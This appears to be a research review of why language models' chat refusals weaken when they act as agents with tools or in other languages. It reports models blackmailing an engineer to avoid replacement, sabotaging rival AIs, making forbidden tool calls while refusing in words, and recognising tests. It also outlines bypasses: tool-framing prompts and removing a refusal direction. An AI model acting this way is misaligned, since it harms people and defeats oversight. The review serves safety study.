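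On the plain rates, Qwen is the only one of the five models that is clearly less safe with tools. It failed to refuse 25% of harmful requests in chat and made unsafe calls on 54% with tools. Llama was slightly worse with tools, at 29% against 24%. Mistral, Gemma and Command-R did worse in chat, with Mistral failing to refuse 56% of requests there and making unsafe calls on 35% with tools. These rates don't measure quite the same thing, because a model that makes no unsafe call may still have given a harmful answer in writing, or may have failed to work out how to use the tool.

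Some divergence would appear even without tools, because models are inconsistent. Suppose a model refuses harmful requests three times out of four, at random. If researchers took the requests it had refused and asked them again in chat, it would answer about a quarter of them. Researchers would need to run this test to know how much of Llama's 23% or Command-R's 10% comes from having tools. Inconsistency is a less likely explanation for Qwen's 52%.

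A request that a model refuses in chat is still less likely to lead to an unsafe tool call. The published rates imply that Llama made unsafe calls on 23% of the requests it refused in chat and about 48% of those it answered. For Qwen the figures are 52% and 62%, and the other three models show the same pattern. Refusals may partly carry over from chat to tools, or models may simply be more likely to refuse the most blatant requests in both settings.

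### Refusing in words after acting

Cartagena and Teixeira looked for mismatches between what a model says and what it does within a single run. Their GAP benchmark, from February 2026, covers six leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. It has 17,420 usable runs in six regulated fields, including drug trials and computer infrastructure. In most runs the user tries to obtain restricted data or get the model to misuse its access, and in 3,887 the request is legitimate.

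The benchmark scores actions and text separately. A run's actions are safe if the model attempts no forbidden tool call. Its text is safe if the final answer contains a refusal and reveals none of the personal data the researchers planted. A mismatch is a run with safe text and at least one attempted forbidden call.

When the system prompt encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 produced safe text in 266 runs, and in 211 of them (79%) it also attempted a forbidden call. This rate was 7% for Claude and between 34% and 53% for the other four models. When the system prompt stressed safety, the rates fell, ranging from 1% for Claude to 31% for DeepSeek V3.2.

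The benchmark scores only the text that comes after all the tool calls have ended, so a refusal in that text doesn't show that GPT-5.2 was saying no while carrying out the request anyway. A model could call a tool, read the result, realize that it shouldn't share the data and refuse. The system prompt made this order especially likely, since it told the models to call the relevant tools before responding.

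Cartagena and Teixeira acknowledge that some refusals may come late, after the model has already made the tool call, but they argue that the call is itself the violation, because in a real system the query reaches the data as soon as it executes. That is a good reason to worry about such calls. But a model that checks too late has a different fault from one whose refusals don't affect its actions, and a developer would probably fix it differently.

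Blocked calls also complicate the 79% figure, which combines all the runs. In a third of them, software blocked forbidden calls and notified the model. If the model then told the user that it couldn't help, the run could count as a mismatch. This seems to have happened often. The published rates imply roughly 1,000 mismatches in total, but only 511 came from the two thirds of runs without blocking, so mismatches were about twice as common in the runs with blocking.

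Neither problem affects Gemma's refusal over the patient record, since Gemma had seen no data and received no denial when it wrote its answer.

GAP also does not compare chat with tool use, although Gupta and colleagues describe it as posing each request once in plain chat and once with tools. Every condition that Cartagena and Teixeira list provides tools, and even the neutral system prompt tells the model to use them. Each request has two versions, one that names the tools and one that only describes the goal. The benchmark shows that a model can make a forbidden tool call and refuse in writing in the same run, but it can't show that the model would have refused without tools.

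### Is a model safe if it hardly uses its tools?

With the neutral system prompt, Claude attempted no forbidden call in 80% of GAP's runs with improper requests, compared with 21% to 33% for the other models. It made no tool calls at all in 74% of those runs, compared with 7% for DeepSeek. When Cartagena and Teixeira excluded runs without tool calls, the share with no forbidden call fell to between 11% and 24% for all six models, with Claude still the highest. They conclude that Claude's advantage comes mainly from not using tools.

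This correction is too harsh. When a user asks for data that the model must not access, making no call is usually the right response. Dropping the runs with no call therefore removes most of Claude's successes and keeps its failures. A model that refused 90 of 100 such requests and made a forbidden call on the other ten would score zero by this method. The range of 11% to 24% usefully describes how models behave once they have started using tools, but it isn't a fairer measure of their safety.

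Harmless requests can help distinguish good judgement from a general reluctance to use tools, because a model with good judgement should use its tools freely when nothing is wrong. Claude made no forbidden calls in 648 legitimate runs, but a model that never used its tools would also have made none.

Gupta and colleagues found that Command-R called a tool on 40% of harmless requests and 11% of harmful ones, so it does call tools less often when a request is harmful. But it also calls them less often in general, since Llama called a tool on 83% of harmless requests. And when Command-R did call a tool on a harmful request, the call was always unsafe. Its low conditioned divergence is therefore due in large part to how rarely it calls tools.

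DeepSeek's results in GAP show how misleading it can be to count runs with no tool calls as safe. When the system prompt encouraged tool use, the share of runs without a forbidden call rose from 21% to 50%, mostly because the share with no calls at all rose from 7% to 35%. Among runs with at least one call, the share without a forbidden one rose only from 14% to 22%. Cartagena and Teixeira could not explain why DeepSeek used its tools less when encouraged to use them more.

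### Tools or wording?

Gupta and colleagues' chat prompts never mention tools, while their prompts for models with tools name them. Qwen may have acted because it had a tool or because the user told it to use one, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't separate these explanations. GAP's results are somewhat reassuring, because it tested two versions of each request and naming the tools made a significant difference for only one of its six models, GPT-5.2.

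The wording of a request can still greatly affect whether a model refuses. *Tool-Framing Bypasses LLM Safety* (2026), a study presented at the machine learning conference ICML, compares 1,040 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair have the same harmful aim, but one states it directly and the other expresses it as a series of tool operations. With the tool wording, refusals fell from 85% to 45% for GPT-OSS-20B, from 77% to 46% for DeepSeek-Chat and from 81% to 70% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

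The effect was strong for fraud and discrimination, and weak for hate speech. This makes sense because fraud can be broken into steps that look like ordinary office work, while hate speech is offensive however the user asks for it. But the prompts in each pair are worded differently, so the study can't isolate the effect of access to tools.

Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, tested Llama-3.1-70B and Mistral-7B on the same prompts, varying only whether the models had a tool for moving money. In 1,500 runs, the models handled transfer requests at a simulated bank that limited each transfer to $1,000 and banned splitting a larger transfer into smaller ones.

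Without the tool, Llama never wrote anything that broke the rules. With the tool, it broke them on 63% of plain requests and on 85% of requests that described the transfer as an internal adjustment. Mistral with the tool broke them on none of the plain requests but on 76% of the requests that described an internal adjustment.

This is a cleaner design, but the measured outcome also differs between the two conditions. A model without a tool can't move money, so Yu and colleagues compare bad written advice in that condition with bad transfers in the other. They report in their abstract that both models complied perfectly without tools, but Mistral's written answers broke the rules in 2% to 18% of runs in three of the five categories. They also tested whether models follow a bank's rules, which differs from refusing a request because it is harmful.

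Yu and colleagues' conclusion that safeguards hide bad behaviour is doubtful for another reason. On requests that required arithmetic, Llama attempted a forbidden transfer in 82% of runs where the system blocked such transfers, but completed one in only 41% of runs where the system allowed them. They take this difference as evidence for their conclusion, but no safeguard operated in the runs where transfers were allowed, so something else must explain the lower figure.

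### Adding the tools one step at a time

*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* points out that Yu and colleagues did not test models that could see the tools but were told to reply in words. Its own experiment includes this condition, and is the best test so far for separating the effect of wording from the effect of tool access. It tests eight open models on AgentHarm, a standard set of harmful tasks for agents, keeping the requests the same while changing the accompanying instructions and tools.

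The table shows the share of harmful requests that each model refused. In the second column, a system prompt encourages the model to use tools, but none are available. In the third, the model can see the tools but has instructions to answer in ordinary prose. In the last, the model has the tools and instructions to act.

| Model | Chat | Agent prompt, no tools | Tools visible, prose requested | Tools, action requested |
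|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 97.1% | 99.0% | 78.7% | 53.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8% | 96.9% | 81.1% | 29.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1% | 96.3% | 55.1% | 9.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.2% | 97.4% | 71.5% | 60.7% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 72.5% | 80.6% | 64.2% | 45.4% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5% | 94.0% | 87.1% | 78.0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5% | 92.1% | 85.7% | 67.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.8% | 98.1% | 88.9% | 79.4% |

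Access to tools seems to make models refuse less, even without an instruction to use them. The agent prompt alone had little effect, and it raised refusals more often than it lowered them. Visible tools lowered refusals in all eight models, by 6 to 39 points compared with chat, even though the models were told to answer in prose. Telling the models to act lowered refusals further, for a total drop of between 15.5 points (Gemma-4-12B) and 84.4 points (Llama-3.1-8B).

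In chat, seven of the eight models refuse at least 89% of the requests. When the same seven have tools and are instructed to act, their refusal rates range from 10% to 79%. A developer who saw only the chat results would have almost no idea which of them was the safest agent.

Some of the difference could still come from the scoring, because the researchers used a judge model for the conditions without tools and a program that looks for particular tool calls for the conditions with tools. They also switched off the models' extended reasoning where they could, so the results may not apply to models that reason at length before acting.

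In *Tool Specifications Matter*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) found a similar drop with a different set of requests. Llama-3.1-8B refused 58% of them as a chatbot, but only 3% once its input also contained a description of its role as an agent, instructions for using tools and a list of the tools. On AgentHarm, however, Qwen3-8B refused just 11% of harmful requests as an agent in their tests, compared with 54% in the table. The same model can evidently give very different results on the same benchmark under different instructions, so the direction of these changes is more trustworthy than their size.

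### Tools that could not do the harm

In all the experiments above, the tools could carry out at least part of the harmful task. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on requests that combine text with a picture, such as a photograph of a pickpocket and a question about how to do the same. The tools could zoom in on the picture, label what was in it, read any text or run code to analyse it, but they could not carry out an act like pickpocketing.

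All 11 models refused less often when they had the tools. On average, the share of harmful requests they failed to refuse rose by 5.7 percentage points. It rose from 14.6% to 16.8% for GPT-5.4 and from 20.8% to 25.5% for Claude Opus 4.7. GLM-5V-Turbo had the largest increase, 12.6 points. A version of Gemini 3 Flash that Google itself had equipped with image tools failed to refuse 48% of harmful requests, compared with 33% for the ordinary version.

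These increases are much smaller than most of the drops on AgentHarm, but the study separates the effect of tools from the effect of wording more clearly. Takehi and colleagues gave five models either a minimal or a structured prompt, with and without tools. The tools added about 4 points with either prompt, while the structured prompt added at most half a point. The information the tools returned also made little difference. A fake zoom tool that always returned the original picture led to nearly the same number of failures as a real one.

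Takehi and colleagues then looked at requests that the models had refused without tools. When a model had tools but made no calls, it almost always refused again, and failures became more common with each additional call. They suggest that the results of the calls accumulate and obscure the harmful request. That may be right, but the calls could also be a sign that the model was already going to help, since a model that is going to refuse has little need to zoom in on the picture first.

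The study shows that using tools can make a model's written answers less safe. It scored only the final answers, so it did not measure harmful actions.

### An effect that depends on the model and the software

A gap between chat and tool use isn't inevitable. In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026) tested four OpenAI models on 50 harmful chemistry requests, such as how to make a compound more toxic. They gave each request to each model alone, and then to the model inside five scientific agents. Each agent surrounds the model with a harness, which is software that supplies instructions and tools and may call the model several times. They counted a request as successful if any of three attempts got a harmful answer.

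The table shows how much each harness changed the attack success rate (ASR), in percentage points, when the researchers made the requests plainly.

| Harness | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6-Luna | GPT-6-Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CACTUS | +2 | +4 | +4 | -2 |
| ChemToolAgent | +18 | +4 | 0 | 0 |
| Biomni | +22 | +10 | -2 | 0 |
| STELLA | 0 | 0 | -2 | -2 |
| DrugAgent | +70 | +46 | +18 | 0 |

DrugAgent raised GPT-5.2 from 2% to 72% but made no difference to GPT-6-Luna, the newest model in the study. STELLA did not make any model less safe. With 50 requests, a change of 2 points is one request, so most of the small numbers in the table are probably noise.

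Deliberate attacks still succeeded more often against the newest model inside a harness than alone, so it isn't safe in every respect. An agent can also fail to give a harmful answer because of a technical error rather than a refusal. Lee and colleagues don't know which parts of the harnesses caused the increases. Candidates include the tools, the added instructions and the repeated calls to the model.

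### What finished models can't reveal about their training

These experiments are good evidence that many models are less safe with tools than in chat, and that access to tools is part of the reason. They don't show that safety training in chat made any model act less safely, because they only compare the same trained model in two contexts. Yu and colleagues' causal claim is about the effect of giving tools to a model that has already been trained.

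It is not known whether Qwen3-14B would have made unsafe calls on more or fewer than 54% of harmful requests without its safety training. The closest thing to a test is still the experiment on written refusals by Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, which suggests that safety training partly transfers to tool use.

The proposed explanations don't require chat training to have done harm either. Cartagena and Teixeira suggest that safety training shaped what models write but had less effect on how they choose tools. Gupta and colleagues found that having tools weakens an internal signal associated with refusal in four of their five models, but they didn't trace this to any stage of training. Pan and colleagues suggest that training in tool use, rather than safety training, may have taught models to treat a formatted list of tools as a cue to act.

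*Tool Mediation* does not establish whether the gap comes from pretraining, instruction training, safety training, training in tool use or some combination. Outside researchers seldom know enough about a model's training to tell, but developers do, and Anthropic has published an account of how it trained its models to work as agents.

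## Why did models trained for safety in chat misbehave as agents?

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, investigated why Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes resorted to blackmail when they worked as agents. They concluded that safety training, nearly all of it in chat, had not fully covered agentic work, so the models fell back on habits from pretraining. Their evidence suggests that the chat training made the models slightly safer as agents, which would be weak partial transfer. They also found several ways to repair the behaviour, the most efficient of which used only chat.

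### The blackmail test

In the test, a model works as an assistant at a fictional company. Its system prompt gives it a goal, such as serving American interests, and it can read and send email. It can learn from the emails that the company is about to replace it and that the engineer in charge of the replacement is having an affair. The researchers measure how often the model threatens to expose the affair unless the engineer calls off the replacement.

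Other models besides Claude also failed. Willison's *Agentic Misalignment* notes that Anthropic tested 16 models. VentureBeat's *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate against executives* gives blackmail rates between 65% and 96% for models from the leading developers, with Claude Opus 4 at 96%.

In most of the experiments described so far, a user asks for something harmful and the model should refuse. In this test, nobody asks the model to blackmail anyone. If it does, it came up with the idea itself, so a model that refuses every harmful request could still fail.

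The models that failed could often identify blackmail as wrong. In one transcript that Kutasov and colleagues published, the model wrote that using the affair "could be considered blackmail", called this an ethical grey area, and went ahead because a shutdown would end its ability to serve American interests. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* reports that earlier Claude models often reasoned this way, but that the company had never seen Claude do anything comparably bad in real use.

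Anthropic later added two more kinds of scenario, in which a model can sabotage a competing AI's research or frame someone for a crime. Researchers call these tests honeypots because each gives the model a tempting opportunity to misbehave. The misalignment rate is the share of runs in which the model misbehaves.

When Anthropic trained the Claude 4 models, the vast majority of its safety data was ordinary chat data for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), with no examples of agents using tools. Kutasov and colleagues write that this had been enough while people mostly used the models for chat.

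### Was the safety training to blame?

They considered three explanations. Safety training might have rewarded the behaviour by accident, which would be negative transfer. Other post-training, such as coding, might have generalized badly, in which case the safety data would not be the cause. Or safety training might never have taught the models what to do in such a situation, so they fell back on what they had learned in pretraining.

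Kutasov and colleagues think this last explanation is largely right. On their account, the model treats the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continues it the way such stories usually go. Pretraining data includes a lot of science fiction, in which AI systems often resist being shut down.

Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more in versions of the research sabotage test that gave the AI a randomly chosen name than in the version that called it Claude, though the rate was still quite high in that version. Kutasov and colleagues infer that safety training shaped a character called Claude, and that the model loses some of the benefit when it plays a different character. If so, the training did carry over to agent work to some extent. But an unfamiliar name might also make the scenario look more like fiction, which would raise the rate regardless of safety training.

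*Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's shorter account of the same work, gives more direct evidence from a training run. Anthropic put a smaller model through a scaled-down version of post-training that focused on safety data. The model's misalignment rate fell slightly and levelled off early.

The blackmail rate fell as chat safety training went on. It should have risen if the training had been rewarding blackmail or something closely related to it. This test showed no negative transfer relative to the model before the training. More of the same data soon stopped lowering the rate, which fits the idea of a gap.

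This is good evidence against the first explanation, but it comes from a small model and a short version of the process, and Opus 4 might have responded differently. The baseline model in Kutasov and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiments had also seen a small amount of safety data during supervised fine-tuning (SFT), so it would already include any harm done at that stage. They didn't train a comparison copy on unrelated tasks, so they can't rule out negative transfer by that stricter standard.

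The run provides less evidence about whether other training was to blame, because it concentrated on safety data. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a model on harmless records of agents at work raised its rate of leaking information from 4.6% to between 11.0% and 15.5%, depending on which model had written the records. So ordinary agent training can make a model less safe even when the data contains no bad examples. Blackmail stayed near zero in the same experiment, which suggests that such training probably didn't cause Claude's blackmail.

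The most useful comparison would be between two copies of one pretrained model, both given the same training in coding and agent work, but only one given safety training in chat. Kutasov and colleagues don't report this comparison, so they can show which way the rate moved during one stage of safety training, but not how safety training as a whole affected Claude 4.

### Which stories?

On social media, Anthropic also made a narrower claim, attributing the blackmail to internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in preserving itself. *Anthropic's focus on hyperstition*, an essay critical of the company, objects that the research doesn't establish this and offers two other explanations that fit the same results. The model may have copied stories about people who blackmail each other, prompted by a plot in which the affair serves only as blackmail material, or reinforcement learning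 may have given it a weak drive for power. In either case, training on many stories about well-behaved AI could have suppressed the behaviour.

The objection seems right, though limited. Showing that a fix works doesn't show what caused the problem, and most of Kutasov and colleagues' evidence is of this kind. Someone who replied to the essay reasonably pointed out in the researchers' defence that changing only the pretraining-style text did change behaviour after ordinary post-training. Pretraining must therefore have some influence on how the finished model acts in these scenarios.

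It hardly matters for negative transfer whether the model was copying fictional robots or disgruntled employees, since both come from pretraining. If the model had instead learned a drive for power in reinforcement learning, post-training would have caused the harm, which would matter a great deal.

### Reasons worked better than examples

The obvious fix was to train on scenarios like the honeypot tests, so Kutasov and colleagues had Claude write tens of thousands of them, each with a goal and an unethical way of reaching it. They collected the model's own responses, kept about 10,000 in which it had not taken the unethical route, and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on those.

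Training on examples of an AI behaving well in almost the same situations as the tests helped surprisingly little. The misalignment rate, averaged over the blackmail, sabotage and framing tests, fell only from 22% to 15%. Selecting the training responses with the preference model that Anthropic used for RLHF worked even worse. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that this model was no better than Claude at recognising good behaviour in such a setting. If so, more reinforcement learning alone can't fix the problem, because the preference model's scores are unreliable there.

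The researchers then generated new responses using a system prompt instructing the model to think carefully about the role of AI agents, be open about what it was doing, and leave final decisions to people. They deleted these instructions before training, so the new model learned only from the scenarios and the better responses.

The original responses did little to explain why the AI behaved well. In one, an AI that assesses damage to fishing boats has the chance to sabotage a rival system. It spends most of its answer on the rival's safety record, then declines in a sentence or two. With the added instructions, an AI in a similar scenario also behaves well but explains its reasons at greater length, covering its duty not to deceive, the rule against falsifying records and the proper way to object to an unfair decision.

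The table shows the average misalignment rate on the three tests after each kind of training.

| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Amount (tokens) | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | n/a | 22% |
| Near-copies of the tests, safe actions | about 30 million | 15% |
| Near-copies, safe actions with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more data | about 85 million | about 1% |
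| Chat advice on other people's dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

In the last row's dataset, which Kutasov and colleagues call "difficult advice", a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or getting round some form of oversight, and asks the AI what to do. The AI has no tools and faces no dilemma of its own. One user, for example, designs cyber defences for a power grid. Staff must approve any automatic defence that affects more than 10% of the network, attackers are exploiting the delay, and the user asks how far to raise the limit. Claude declines to pick a number, says the decision belongs to the people responsible for the grid, and suggests ways to speed up approval.

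Training on three million tokens of such conversations worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of near-copies, which Kutasov and colleagues report as a "28×" improvement. After this training, a model in the blackmail scenario listed five options and accepted its replacement. It wrote that using the affair would be "a fundamental betrayal of basic ethical principles".

Most of the improvement came from the quality of the answers. Claude drafted each answer, then rewrote it while referring to the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, the company's written account of how Claude should think and behave. Without this final rewrite, the misalignment rate was 19%, barely better than with no extra training. Leaving out an earlier step, in which Claude improved the user's question, raised the rate only to 2%, an increase within the margin of error.

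This result complicates Anthropic's explanation. If the old safety data failed because it contained no tool use, more chat data shouldn't have fixed the problem, but it did, almost completely. The subject matter of the old data may have mattered more than its lack of tools. Advising the grid engineer gives a model much more practice in weighing its goal against the rules than refusing to help with a crime does. Safety training in chat can evidently transfer very well to agents when it teaches something they need.

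The advice was also closer to the blackmail test than its form suggests. To produce it, Kutasov and colleagues first gave Claude a summary of the behaviour that worried them (a willingness to take extreme action to advance its own interests) and asked for relevant principles. A developer who doesn't yet know what is going wrong can't target the training data as well.

### Documents and stories

If the models were falling back on behaviour learned in pretraining, another fix would be to change that behaviour before chat training. Kutasov and colleagues took a base model, trained it further on text written by Claude in the style of ordinary documents, and then gave it general chat training. Their first experiment used 14 million tokens of fiction about AI systems that behave in line with the constitution. The misalignment rate fell significantly, even though the stories didn't involve blackmail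 or resemble the other honeypots.

The researchers then added blog posts, podcast transcripts and academic papers about the constitution, along with stories whose narrators describe a character's inner life. Some of these stories show an AI setting boundaries or staying calm in a hard conversation. A large set of documents, with an emphasis on stories, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and the rate was still falling when the amount of text reached about 350 million tokens.

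The documents alone are not a sufficient fix, because a model that blackmails someone in a fifth of runs isn't safe. They also required far more text than the advice did, though the two can't be compared exactly because the starting rates and tests differ. The documents are mainly useful here as evidence about causes, since the later chat training stayed the same.

The improvement also seems to last. Kutasov and colleagues used reinforcement learning on safety tasks to train four versions of a small model, three of which had already been trained on the constitutional documents. Anthropic reports that the versions that started out better aligned stayed better aligned throughout. But the models hadn't fully taken on the character. They answered differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what they themselves believe, and even Claude Opus 4.5 does this.

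Other researchers have had less success with training on documents. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes an experiment from March 2026 on a model similar to o4-mini. OpenAI trained one copy on about 340 million tokens of documents about AI systems that behave well, another on the same amount about AI systems that behave badly, and a third on neither. The documents came from *Alignment Pretraining*, where they had clearly affected models' answers to multiple-choice questions. All three copies were then trained in reasoning, and none had safety training.

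The three copies' average scores didn't differ significantly on tests of agents, such as whether a model cheats on an impossible coding task. On a version of the blackmail test, the copy trained on documents about good behaviour did best, which fits Anthropic's result. But the copy trained on documents about bad behaviour also did better than the one trained on neither, which doesn't fit well with the theory that stories about evil AI cause blackmail. OpenAI's researchers suggest that both sets of documents may have made the model more alert to the issue.

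OpenAI's documents described AI systems choosing between a good and a bad action, while Anthropic's described the character of one particular AI, and the model then played that character. This difference may explain why Anthropic's documents worked better, though nobody has tested the two kinds side by side.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) found in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* that such training is easily undone. Their models assigned ships to trade routes and could either follow a charter of rules or maximize profit. A model that had read 190 million tokens about the charter followed it 90% of the time when its later training examples fitted both motives. When 2% of those examples favoured profit, it followed the charter 13% of the time. It still described and endorsed the charter in chat about as often as before, so a test that used only chat would have missed the change.

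Baines and colleagues also tested rules that appeared in the documents but never in the later examples, which is close to the position of an agent in a situation that its safety training didn't cover. Reading the documents raised the rate of following these rules from 19% to 53% for GLM-4.5-Air, and from 26% to 37% for a Gemma model. The training did carry over to these rules, but not enough for a developer to rely on it. Baines and colleagues acknowledge that their methods may not match those of the leading companies.

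### Tools that the model never needed

Kutasov and colleagues also tried a simple change to the reinforcement learning. Most of the safety tasks consisted of a harmful message from a user, with a short system prompt or none. The researchers did not change the messages, but for some tasks they added tool descriptions and wrote longer, more varied system prompts. The tools were not useful for the request, and a person was always in the conversation.

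Models trained on the mixture improved faster on the honeypots than models trained on plain chat. Kutasov and colleagues call the effect substantial in their introduction and "small but significant" where they describe the experiment. The second description is probably more accurate. They changed the tools and the system prompts together, so the result can't show how much the tools contributed.

This experiment comes closest to comparing safety training in one context with similar training spread over several. Chat-only training left the models less safe as agents than the broader training could have made them, but only because they missed that improvement.

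### A repair that spoiled the test

Training on near-copies of the honeypots lowered the measured rate of misalignment, to about 1% in the best case, but did not reduce misalignment in Anthropic's automated audits, where another model generates a wide range of situations and checks for bad behaviour. The model trained on advice did better in an older version of those audits than the models trained on near-copies, though all of them had learned to pass the honeypots.

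Kutasov and colleagues regard training on near-copies of the blackmail test as a danger, because the test was valuable mainly as a sign of a wider problem. It has only a few scenarios, and whether a model blackmails this particular fictional engineer matters little in itself. If a model has never trained on anything similar, a high blackmail rate suggests that it may also behave badly in situations nobody has tested. After training on near-copies, a low rate may mean only that the model has learned what to do in this kind of story, so the developer may still have the wider problem but can no longer rely on the test to detect it.

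Anthropic used near-copies of the honeypot tests in training the released models Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. It counted two deceptive actions by Sonnet 4.5 on about 52,000 prompts from those tests. Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.5 on conversations in which the user faces the temptation, and never on honeypots. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 both did extremely well on the blackmail test, but Kutasov and colleagues report that Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training.

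The two models differ in size and in much of their other training, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the near-copies. Sonnet 4.5 also wasn't a bad model for its time. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, an early version acted to preserve itself 1.9 times less often than Sonnet 4 did. The experimental models that differed only in their extra training data are better evidence for the warning.

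Sonnet 4.5 also often said that it was probably being tested. In the Institute's scenarios, it did so unprompted 16.6% of the time, compared with 3.5% for Sonnet 4. Anthropic suspected this was connected to safety training that had come to cover situations similar to the tests. When its researchers suppressed the internal signals associated with recognizing a test, misbehaviour increased in some cases, but the model was still at least as well aligned as earlier Claude models, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*.

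Avoiding near-copies didn't solve this. An early version of Opus 4.5 was less likely than Sonnet 4.5 to mention being tested, but the finished model was about as likely to. Suppressing the signals made Opus 4.5 blackmail slightly more often in some runs and made no difference in the sabotage and framing tests. Anthropic no longer treats these honeypots as its main evidence about such behaviour. It later reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more than earlier models, but that this had only modest effects on its behaviour.

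This makes Anthropic's headline result, a perfect score on the blackmail test for every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, somewhat less impressive. Haiku 4.5 had trained on near-copies of the test. When Anthropic released the model, it withheld the full honeypot results because Haiku 4.5 had clearly recognized the scenarios, and said it did not trust the results to represent behaviour in real situations. The scores of Opus 4.5 and its successors are better evidence, but the scenarios have been public since 2025. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), which reran two of them on newer models, concludes that a real test will need "harder, less-public scenarios".

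Blackmail rates are also a poor guide to other kinds of harm, since in one experiment leaking rose but blackmail didn't. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports new failures in later agents, including Claude models released after the repair.

Nearly all the evidence for these repairs comes from small and medium-sized Claude models. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) offer some support from OpenAI in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*. Training on realistic scenarios that called for beneficial traits improved behaviour outside the training domains. Kutasov and colleagues caution that their methods may work differently on another developer's models, and they don't expect these methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if other parts of its training reward cheating.

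## What happens inside a model when a refusal fails to carry over?

A model that answers a harmful request in Swahili may have failed to detect the harm, or it may have detected the harm and answered anyway. Researchers can't distinguish these failures from the answer alone, so they have examined what happens inside models as the models read a request. Most of the evidence, for both languages and tools, suggests that the model detects the harm, but that this leads to a refusal less often than in English chat.

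That would explain a safety gap, but not how safety training could make a model's behaviour worse in another context. It could do so by changing the parameters that all contexts share, but nobody seems to have measured whether it does.

### Activations and the refusal direction

As a model processes a request, it represents each token as a long list of numbers called an activation, which dozens of layers adjust in turn. An activation can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, so researchers can check whether the activations for harmful requests lie in a different part of that space from those for harmless ones.

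Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found that they do, and that the difference controls refusals. They ran 13 open chat models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, averaged the activations for each group, and subtracted one average from the other:

$$r = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{t \in H} x(t) - \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{t \in N} x(t)$$

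Here $H$ is the set of harmful instructions, $N$ the set of harmless ones, $x(t)$ the activation for instruction $t$, and $r$ the resulting refusal direction. Each layer and token has its own activation, so the researchers calculated many candidate directions and kept the one that best controlled refusals on a separate set of instructions.

Suppose an activation had only two numbers, and averaged (4, 5) on harmful requests and (1, 1) on harmless ones. The refusal direction is the difference between these averages, (3, 4). Dividing it by its length, 5, gives (0.6, 0.8). To score a new request along this direction, we multiply the matching numbers and add the results. A request with activation (3, 3) scores 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 3 = 4.2, compared with 6.4 for the average harmful request and 1.4 for the average harmless one.

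Researchers can also change the activation while the model runs. Subtracting 4.2 × (0.6, 0.8) from (3, 3) leaves (0.48, -0.36), which scores zero along the refusal direction. Adding (3, 4) to the harmless average of (1, 1) gives (4, 5), the harmful average.

Both changes had the expected effect on real models. After Arditi and colleagues removed the direction at every layer, Llama-3-8B wrote an article falsely claiming that a US president was addicted to heroin. When they added the direction at a single layer, Gemma-7B refused to list the benefits of yoga, which it called "dangerous and potentially harmful". Editing a model's parameters can make the removal permanent.

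The name is slightly misleading, because the formula compares harmful requests with harmless ones rather than refused requests with answered ones. *Minionese* (2026) describes work by Zhao and colleagues (2025), who found one direction for whether a request is harmful and another for whether the model refuses. They also found that some jailbreaks suppress the refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) finds a distinct direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, though adding any one of them has much the same effect on behaviour.

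### Is the direction the same in every language?

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, translated the prompts that Arditi and colleagues had used into 13 other languages. When they removed the refusal direction calculated from English prompts, models answered far more harmful requests in every language. Removing directions calculated from German, Chinese or Thai prompts worked about as well, and models then answered roughly 90% or more of harmful requests.

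Wang and colleagues explain this by the angles between the directions, measured by cosine similarity. This is 1 for directions that point the same way, 0 for directions at right angles and -1 for opposite directions. The similarity between the directions for different languages was consistently high.

If the direction is shared, something else must explain why refusals fail in some languages. Wang and colleagues suggest that models separate harmful from harmless requests less clearly outside English. Their figures fit this only loosely. On a standard measure of separation, Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.50 in English, 0.22 in German and 0.32 in Yoruba. By this measure, it separated requests better in Yoruba than in German, yet it answered 83% of harmful requests in Yoruba and only 3.5% in German.

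Yoruba was also the only language in the study with very little data. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* repeats the experiment on Qwen2.5-14B with Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. The table shows the share of harmful requests that the model answered after each direction was removed.

| Direction removed | English | Belarusian | Bashkir | Tajik |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9% | 24.7% | 87.9% | 92.0% |
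| English | 99.8% | 99.8% | 97.7% | 99.1% |
| Belarusian | 93.2% | 95.5% | 89.5% | 96.5% |
| Bashkir | 5.9% | 43.9% | 72.2% | 84.6% |
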